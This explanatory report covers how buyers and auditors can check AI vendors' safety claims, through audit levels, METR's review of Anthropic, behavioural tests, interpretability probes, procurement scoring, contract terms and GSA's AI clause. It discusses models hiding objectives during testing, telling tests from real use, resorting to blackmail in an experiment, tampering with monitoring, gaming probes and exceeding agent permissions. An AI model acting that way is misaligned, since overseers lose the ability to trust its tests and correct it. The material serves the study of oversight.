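A test result applies to the version tested. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to plan for version control, get vendors to commit to being open about changes, and include procedures in the contract for restoring an earlier version. Notice of changes is especially important when a vendor builds on another developer's model, because a chatbot can then change even if the vendor doesn't touch its own software.

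The simplest way to check an update is to give the old and new versions the same questions and review the answers that changed. If the update fixes 30 unsafe answers but introduces 25 new ones, the overall rate will hardly change, even though the new failures may be worse. The buyer should add fresh questions each time so that the vendor cannot tune the system to the old ones.

Some changes will arrive without notice, so the city also needs to sample live answers. Suppose staff check 100 answers a week from a chatbot that normally fails 5% of the time, and investigate whenever they find ten or more failures. They would get a false alarm about once every 35 weeks. If the failure rate doubled to 10%, they would have a 55% chance of noticing in the first week and an 80% chance within two weeks. This is a good result for about five hours' work a week, but the same sample would almost never catch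 a failure that affects one answer in 100,000.

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking the parts of a developer's work that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. Auditors might examine how a company makes safety decisions once or twice a year, review a model after each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for day-to-day behaviour. Each certificate would state the version and conditions it depends on, and would become invalid when they changed. If every small update cancelled the certificate, it would hardly ever be valid, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which changes matter.

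### Four levels of audit

A city can test a chatbot's answers, but it cannot find out how the developer trained the underlying model, whether the developer left out bad results or how well it protects the model from theft. An outside auditor could, given enough access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust:

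| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of models, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
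| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, staff and safety decisions, with automated monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

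The levels mainly help a buyer judge how far to trust a reassuring conclusion. A level 1 auditor might report that, in three weeks, it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company had followed its release procedure. These checks would make it much harder for the company to get away with publishing only favourable results, but both auditors would still be assuming that the company was not actively deceiving them.

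Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced models, and level 2 in the near term for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already possible and level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from wider auditing. Even so, their account of what each level cannot detect is unusually frank for such a proposal.

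These prices are far too high for one city's chatbot, but a developer could spread them across its customers. A $600,000 audit shared by 1,000 public bodies would cost each $600. The city would still need its own test, because an audit of the underlying model does not cover the instructions, documents and filters that the chatbot's vendor adds. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by examining only one part.

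They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would give companies an incentive to cooperate, if the auditor can afford to lose the client. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An investigation by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what access adds. METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because Anthropic's rules treat a large speed-up as a warning sign. The investigation resembled a level 2 audit in length and access but covered a much narrower question.

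METR received scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at the public ones could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. With the internal scores included, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

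METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, said AI had substantially sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the confidential version was just under a doubling, but that Anthropic thought it might plausibly have passed that point. METR calculated from the confidential version that one of the main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

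The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. The access also led METR to agree, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

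#### What the redactions left out

Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

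Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but not from a second auditor or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some regulators could receive full reports while the public gets a shorter version.

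The extent of redaction varies. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks were justified on balance. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A buyer should look for such a statement before relying on an audit summary.

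METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. It still depends on developers for access, and one that dislikes a report could refuse to take part in the next. So far, this does not seem to have made METR lenient. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems including its sample size and question framing.

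### What behavioural tests cannot establish

All the tests in this section up to the higher audit levels are behavioural: they examine what a system does, not how it works inside. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests cannot support a claim that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that has none.

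Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with that objective would reveal it in 1% of test cases, it would get through 300 independent cases undetected only about 5% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a clean run would therefore reduce the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. But if such a model would never reveal its objective during a test, it would always have a clean run, so the estimate would stay at 10% however many cases the auditor ran.

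The argument is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but real models may conceal theirs less well. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, so behavioural tests can find serious problems. A single clear instance disproves an absence claim. But nobody knows how often a capable model with a hidden objective would reveal it during testing, so an auditor cannot say how strongly a clean run supports the claim. In the same experiment, models distinguished between tests and real use, which makes the 1% assumption look risky.

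Better behavioural tests and a well-argued safety case might still be enough for many purposes. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or evidence that a model has a certain ability. The housing chatbot's claim is also narrow. If the chatbot gives unsafe advice on fewer than 1% of residents' questions, the city does not need to know why. But the result depends on the chatbot behaving the same way after the test as during it, which the city can check by sampling live answers.

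A claim that a system never does something often has a narrower version that a buyer can test. For example, a vendor might say that its AI agent never exceeds its permissions. A tester who gave the agent 3,000 typical tasks and saw no unauthorised action could report that the rate was below 0.1% for tasks of that kind. That would probably be enough for a city that uses the agent to schedule repairs and can undo a mistake. It would not be enough for a system that could do irreversible damage with a single action, especially if the model could detect when it was unmonitored.

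#### Looking inside the model

For claims about hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

These results are impressive, but when deception is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with those error rates would flag about ten honest responses for every deceptive one. The probe would be useful for choosing which responses to investigate, but a flag wouldn't prove that a response was deceptive. A developer could also train a model to look honest to the probe without making it more honest.

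Seth and Sankarapu propose combining probes with two other kinds of evidence. Researchers would disable parts of the model to see which ones produce a safe response, and compare the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three tests in a secure environment, with a fixed limit on computing power. Seth and Sankarapu admit that agreement among the three could still be misleading and that the full procedure is not yet practical for the largest models. If a pilot fails, they recommend that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

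## Award rules and contract terms that discourage overstatement

A test discourages overstatement only if a vendor loses something by failing it. Buyers can create that risk with award rules that give points for past delivery instead of promises, or with contracts that make payment depend on results. The best evidence on award rules comes from a utility in Rome that began grading its contractors in 2007.

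### A past-performance score in Rome

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. It hires contractors to maintain and upgrade its power grid, and used to choose them on price alone. After several deadly accidents, its managers wanted safer and better work. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016), Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini studied the reform that followed, which they had helped to design. Their involvement gave them unusually detailed data but also a stake in the reform's success.

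Acea's engineers listed 136 items that inspectors could check at a worksite, 51 on safety and 85 on quality. Each item scored 1 if the contractor complied and 0 if it did not. The average audit covered 34 items because many applied only to certain jobs. Acea chose the sites at random and sent randomly formed teams of three engineers, which made it harder for contractors to befriend or bribe their inspectors.

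A contractor's reputation index was the weighted share of checks it had passed in the previous 12 months, with weights from 2 to 10. Acea planned to award contracts by this formula:

score = 0.75 × (1 − price / reserve price) + 0.25 × reputation index

Contractors bid discounts from a published reserve price. Promises earned no points, but a contractor that raised its index from 0.25 to 0.90 would gain 0.1625 points, as much as from a further discount of almost 22 percentage points. The average winning discount before the reform was also about 22%, so a contractor with a bad record would have had to offer roughly double that to beat one with a good record.

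The new audits began in October 2007, and Acea at first told contractors only that it was modernising its paperwork. It revealed the planned award formula on 20 December. Compliance had been about 25% until then, but it passed 80% before Acea held its first auction under the formula, in May 2010, and later settled at around 90%. Contractors were building up a record for the auctions they expected, so most of the improvement came while Acea was still choosing among them on price alone.

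The table gives the share of checks that contractors passed in four of the 12 categories:

| Category | Before the announcement | Announced, not yet used | Scoring in use | After scoring ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksite regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Worksite safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Execution of the works | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Underground works | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

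#### Whether the score caused the improvement

Decarolis and colleagues had no comparison group for compliance, because they had no similar audits of other utilities' contractors. The 25% figure also rests on only about two months of audits. Still, the timing is persuasive. A statistical test for sudden changes, with no date specified in advance, found one at the first announcement. Contractors that Acea had never audited before the announcement improved too, so practice with the new audits doesn't explain the change.

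Contractors also responded to the weights. They were more likely to fail the heavily weighted items than the others before the announcement, but more likely to pass them afterwards. They fixed cheap, easy problems, such as missing helmets and warning signs, faster than problems like inadequate machinery.

This is good evidence that the formula changed their behaviour, but it also suggests that a vendor that knows a city gives most weight to invented facts might fix those and neglect missed appeal deadlines. At Acea, the measures outside the index did not get worse. Cost overruns and delays stayed about the same, and blackouts became rarer, both in absolute terms and compared with other Italian electricity distributors. Acea had left its water business out of the reform, and water leakage did not improve, which makes it less likely that Acea was simply becoming a better-run company.

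The blackout comparison is weaker evidence than the jump in compliance, because a grid improves gradually as contractors work on more of it, and other things can change in the meantime. Acea's own engineers also did the scoring, and nobody independently repeated their checks, unlike in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated pollution audits. Acea's engineers had no direct financial or career reason to give higher scores, but they knew what the reform was for.

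The improvement came mainly from existing contractors working differently, not from better ones replacing them. Nearly all of them improved, and those that bid both before and after the announcement stopped offering suspiciously low prices. The problem at Acea seems to have been mostly moral hazard, meaning that contractors could do good work but had little reason to.

#### What it did to prices

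For prices, Decarolis and colleagues could compare Acea with other public buyers of the same kind of work, and they found no significant overall change after the announcement. But on simple averages, Acea's winning discount fell from 21.7% to 19.0%, while the other buyers' rose from 21.3% to 23.0%. If the reform caused the whole difference between those changes, Acea paid about 4.4% of the reserve price more than it otherwise would have.

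Even then, the benefits would probably have exceeded the extra cost. The Acea auctions in this part of the study were worth roughly €30 million a year, so the extra cost would have been below €2 million a year. Decarolis and colleagues value the prevented deaths at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year and the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million, although both figures depend on assumptions about what a life or an hour of electricity is worth.

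Prices fell at first, probably because contractors had to win work to be audited and earn a score, which made winning more valuable. They rose once nearly every contractor had a good record, presumably because good work costs more. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the two effects cancelled out on average. But the cost of good work would outlast the early discount, so a buyer that kept such a system for ten years might pay more than the average suggests.

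#### Why the scoring ended

Acea used the formula in only 36 auctions. Its lawyers worried that it broke EU procurement law, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that award criteria must concern the offer and not the bidder's characteristics, such as past performance. The rule exists because buyers could use supplier scores to favour local firms. Whether Acea's formula broke the law was disputed, but a new management team dropped it in June 2011 and went back to awarding contracts on price.

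But Acea kept the audits and gave its inspectors the power to halt a job after a major violation until the contractor proved it was fixing the problem. Compliance stayed around 90%. The new power may explain part of this, so the long-run results do not show that a past-performance score alone would have such a lasting effect.

#### Using such a score for AI

The main attraction for AI buyers is that a vendor would earn points for having delivered 99% to another customer, not for claiming it. But Acea was a large, regular customer. Its engineers carried out 8,974 audits of 73 contractors in under ten years, or about 120 per contractor, while a city might buy one chatbot in that time. Cities would have to pool their test results, and a result from one city might not apply to another where users ask different questions, or to the version of the product the vendor now sells.

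Contractors could also exploit the rule for newcomers. Acea planned to give a new bidder the average index of its rivals so that it could compete without a record, and to do the same for any contractor with fewer than seven audits in the past 12 months. If the average was 0.9, a contractor with an index of 0.6 could have gained the equivalent of a 10-point discount by staying away for a year or, if nobody noticed, by returning under a new name. An AI start-up could change its name more easily than a contractor that owns heavy equipment.

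### Deposits in renewable energy auctions

A deposit can discourage overpromising by a vendor that has no track record to protect. Governments widely use deposits in renewable energy auctions, where developers bid the lowest level of support they would accept to build a wind or solar farm. A developer may win with a bid that is profitable only if equipment gets cheaper, then abandon the project if it does not.

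*Policy relevant lessons from research on renewable energy auctions*, by Anatolitis, del Río and colleagues, summarises a database of 434 European auctions held between 2011 and 2021. In 377 of them (87%), bidders had to meet a financial condition, such as lodging a deposit they would lose if they did not build. In 415 (96%), they had to meet a material condition, typically by showing that the project was already under way, for instance with a permit or a site.

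In the earlier default example, a vendor willing to walk away could bid $650,000 for a job that a reliable vendor could not take on for less than $900,000. Each dollar of deposit raises the unreliable vendor's break-even bid by a dollar, so a $100,000 deposit raises it to $750,000 and a $250,000 deposit removes that vendor's advantage.

That is more than a quarter of the price, and reliable vendors have to put up the money too. At an interest rate of 8%, tying up $250,000 for a year costs $20,000, which they would probably add to their bids. A small company with an excellent product might be unable to bid.

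Having fewer bidders can make the winner worse. In the example of five honest chatbot vendors, the vendor with the highest claim had an average true safe-response rate of 92.1%. If a deposit kept three of the five away regardless of quality, that average would fall to 91.0%. It would fall less if the deposit mainly deterred vendors that expected to fail, as intended.

The evidence from real auctions is inconclusive. Governments require deposits so that more of the winning projects get built, but Anatolitis and colleagues had too little information on completed projects to draw firm conclusions about the share that developers finished on time. They urge governments to monitor and publish this share. Even with better records, the effect of entry requirements would be hard to measure, because only 19 of the 434 auctions had no material ones. Projects can also fail for reasons that no deposit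 would change, such as local opposition or a shortage of grid connections.

It is just as hard to say how many bidders the requirements put off. Some German onshore wind auctions attracted too few bids, but Anatolitis and colleagues attribute this partly to local opposition, which limited the available sites. Several governments have given small bidders easier terms, so they clearly think the burden on these bidders matters. Such terms can include lighter entry requirements, a reserved share of the budget or a bonus on top of the price. Hungary, Greece and Poland set aside separate budgets or quantities for small plants, and Denmark held a special auction in 2018 for solar plants below one megawatt. These arrangements protect variety among bidders, but Anatolitis and colleagues note that protecting variety can conflict with keeping support costs low.

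A city could copy the material requirement more easily than the deposit. It might accept offers only from vendors with a working chatbot that the city can test. This would exclude vendors that have only a plan, without requiring the others to lock up cash. Deposits are also harder to enforce for chatbots than for wind farms, because anyone can see whether a wind farm exists, but someone has to measure a shortfall in safety before the city can keep the money.

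### Contract terms for AI

Once the city chooses a vendor, several contract terms can make an overstatement expensive. They affect different parts of the earlier inflation formula, in which a vendor weighs the gain from exaggerating against the penalty and the chance of detection.

#### Measurable warranties

A warranty is a promise in a contract that includes a remedy if the promise is broken. The chatbot vendor could warrant that fewer than 1% of the chatbot's answers to residents' questions will be unsafe, as measured every quarter by an agreed test, and promise to pay the city a fixed amount for each percentage point above that.

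In the first tender example, Vendor A claimed 99% when its true rate was 95%, and so avoided a price cut of about $145,000. A warranty payment of $40,000 per percentage point of shortfall would have cost it $160,000, enough to make the exaggeration unprofitable if the city was certain to measure the shortfall correctly. If the city had only a 50% chance of detecting the shortfall, the payment would have to be at least $72,500 per point.

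A vendor's willingness to offer a warranty also gives the city evidence about the product before anyone tests it. An honest vendor at 99% can offer one at almost no expected cost, while a vendor at 95% has to raise its price or refuse. The city does not have to prove that anyone lied, since the remedy is the same for an honest mistake. But ordinary software terms often disclaim any particular level of performance and limit what the vendor must pay, so a city with little bargaining power may struggle to get a warranty.

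#### Payment on tested results

The city could instead hold back part of the price until the system passes a test. If the system fails, the city already has the money and does not have to sue for it, which matters for a small buyer.

The length of the test affects what honest vendors charge. Suppose a vendor with a true failure rate of 0.5% accurately claims a rate below 1%, and the city holds back $200,000 of a $1 million contract until the vendor passes a test. On the earlier figures, this vendor would pass the 300-question test only 22% of the time, so its expected loss is $156,000. It would pass the 3,000-question test, which allows 20 failures, about 92% of the time, so its expected loss is about $16,000. A vendor with a true rate of 2% would almost certainly fail either test. The short test is therefore a poor choice, because it penalizes good vendors nearly as much as bad ones, and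 good vendors will raise their prices to cover the risk.

One good field trial, the Gujarat pollution audits, has included payment for accuracy, and auditors' reports seemed to become more truthful when the bonus began. The bonus went to the people checking the claims rather than the companies making them. Acea's power to halt work is closer to a payment term for vendors, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the audits and the earlier scoring.

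#### Exit rights

A right to cancel the contract lets the buyer stop paying for a product that does not work as promised. Schools that bought Evolv's weapon scanners typically had no such right, and some gained one only after the FTC took action.

The right to exit a contract is worth little if leaving is too expensive. Suppose a poor chatbot costs the city $200,000 a year in corrections and complaints, and the contract has one year left. If moving to another vendor would cost $300,000, the city will stay, and the vendor can work this out too. The contract therefore also needs terms that keep the cost of moving down, such as a duty to hand over the city's data in a format that another system can read.

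#### Liability for false statements

Contract remedies usually cover what the vendor failed to deliver. Laws against false statements can make the vendor pay more, but liability generally depends on what the vendor knew. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits false claims for federal money is liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor cannot protect itself just by refusing to test its product.

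The law also lets private individuals, often employees, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This is especially useful for AI safety claims, because an engineer who has seen an internal test result of 95% can recognise that a vendor's claim of 99% is false much more easily than a buyer can. The government has used the law against contractors for many decades, but it does not cover claims too vague to be false and is hard to apply to optimistic forecasts. A vendor worried about liability might therefore make its claims vaguer instead of more accurate.

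#### Insurance

If a start-up could not pay a large penalty, requiring it to carry insurance gives the buyer a better chance of compensation and the insurer a reason to check the product.

Suppose a careful vendor has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million claim each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. Fair premiums would be $20,000 and $100,000, an $80,000 advantage for the careful vendor. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge both $60,000. Careful vendors would then have a reason to go without cover if they could, leaving the insurer with the careless ones, which is adverse selection again.

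Insurers have a stronger incentive than certifiers to reject a bad product, because an insurer that accepts one pays the resulting claims, while a certifier that passes one usually keeps its fee. But insurance also reduces the consequences for the vendor, and policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud. Insurance is the least proven of these tools for AI, since the argument for it is mostly theoretical and there is little evidence on whether insured vendors make more accurate safety claims.

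### The US government's AI clause

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, has put several of these ideas into a standard clause for buying large language models. It issued the final version on 28 September 2026 after two public drafts, and the clause took effect on 19 October. GSA has not yet done formal rulemaking, so it used a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can apply before then. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

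The General Services Administration (GSA) AI contract clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools among the products it can cover. Products in which the model is only incidental remain exempt.

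The government may run automated tests of the system for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Under the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would test the product as its users receive it, with its own questions, which it would not have to show the vendor. Such terms make it much harder for a vendor to prepare for the test or to submit a better system than the one it delivers.

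Vendors can aim for a standard only if they know what it is, though. A vendor can reduce its rate of false answers without seeing the government's questions, but it can't easily reduce "ideological content", because nobody has defined the term. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says it could mean very different things to different people.

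Vendors must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails, or makes the system perform worse or less truthfully. Other deadlines apply to other events, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026):

| Event | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days in advance |
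| The model's provider decides to retire it | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the vendor knows of it |
| Incident affecting government data in the model | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day rule helps buyers that would otherwise learn about a worse version from their users. But the March draft started the clock only when the vendor identified the change. Under such a rule, a vendor that rarely tests its updates will have less to report than a careful competitor, so the government's own tests are an important check on the notices. Many vendors also depend on another developer to tell them what has changed in the underlying model, and Legal 500 advises them to require this disclosure in their supply agreements.

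The government can suspend use of the system at any time. The June draft allowed a suspension to last only until the vendor had satisfactorily dealt with its performance problems. A vendor that charges for usage loses income as soon as a suspension begins, but one that has already received an annual fee may not.

If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor may have to pay the costs of removing the system, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the limit is $500,000, so if removal costs $800,000, the agency pays the other $300,000. The cap makes the risk easier for a small company to bear, but once removal costs reach it, a worse failure costs the vendor nothing extra under this term. The payment also doesn't cover harm that the system caused while it was running.

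The exit terms may be more useful. Vendors must support the transfer of government data in open or standard formats and avoid restrictions that would materially hinder a move to another service. At the end of the contract, they must delete the government's data and any customised parts of the model unless told otherwise. An agency that expects a dispute should make sure it has its own copy of the test results before that deletion.

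The clause also overrides vendors' standard commercial terms when the two conflict. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the clause contains no measurable warranty of accuracy or safety, and a vendor that promised 99% accuracy and delivered 95% might well have made reasonable efforts. To hold the vendor to 99%, an agency would have to specify in its own order both that figure and how to measure it.

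It is too early to tell whether the clause makes vendors' claims more accurate, because it has been in force for less than two months. GSA could find out by recording how often agencies run tests, how many notices of decline they receive, and how often the tests reveal an unreported decline. The clause may also reduce competition. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told FedScoop that parts of the final version could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government.

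### When the buyer does not want the safety promise

The tools described so far are meant for a buyer who wants a safer product but has trouble telling which product is safer. Sometimes a buyer objects to the safety measure itself, particularly if it limits what the buyer can do.

GSA's March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it did not require vendors to retrain their models. It would also have given the government a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. Under such terms, a vendor's promise that its model refuses certain lawful but dangerous requests would have been a reason to reject the product.

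The ban has a reasonable case behind it, since a government agency may not want a private company to decide which lawful tasks the agency can carry out, especially if the company can change its policy during the contract. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that the government gets what it pays for, whatever the vendor's commercial or political worries. The case against the ban is that some refusals prevent serious mistakes, and a vendor may know better than a new user where its model is unreliable.

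The June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring. The Mondaq article says that draft still had a "no refusals" requirement. It is not clear whether the final clause kept it. The summaries by Will, Legal 500 and MeriTalk (*GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*) do not mention the requirement, but they may have left it out.

GSA published the March draft soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

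The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Later that month, GSA's price list offered Claude to agencies at a discount, so the designation had not ended all federal interest in the product.

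The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is awkward for vendors because they might use the ability to change a model after delivery to impose their own policies, but they also need it to fix safety faults that buyers find.

The dispute shows that a vendor can lose business by insisting on a safety commitment. It is not evidence that Anthropic overstated anything, and one case cannot show how government buyers usually behave. But other vendors may decide to offer this buyer fewer restrictions while still advertising strict ones to the public, which would be overpromising to everyone else. To make that harder, a tender could require each vendor to list the uses it restricts and publish the restrictions that end up in the contract. This requirement would be separate from the points the tender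 awards for measured failure rates.
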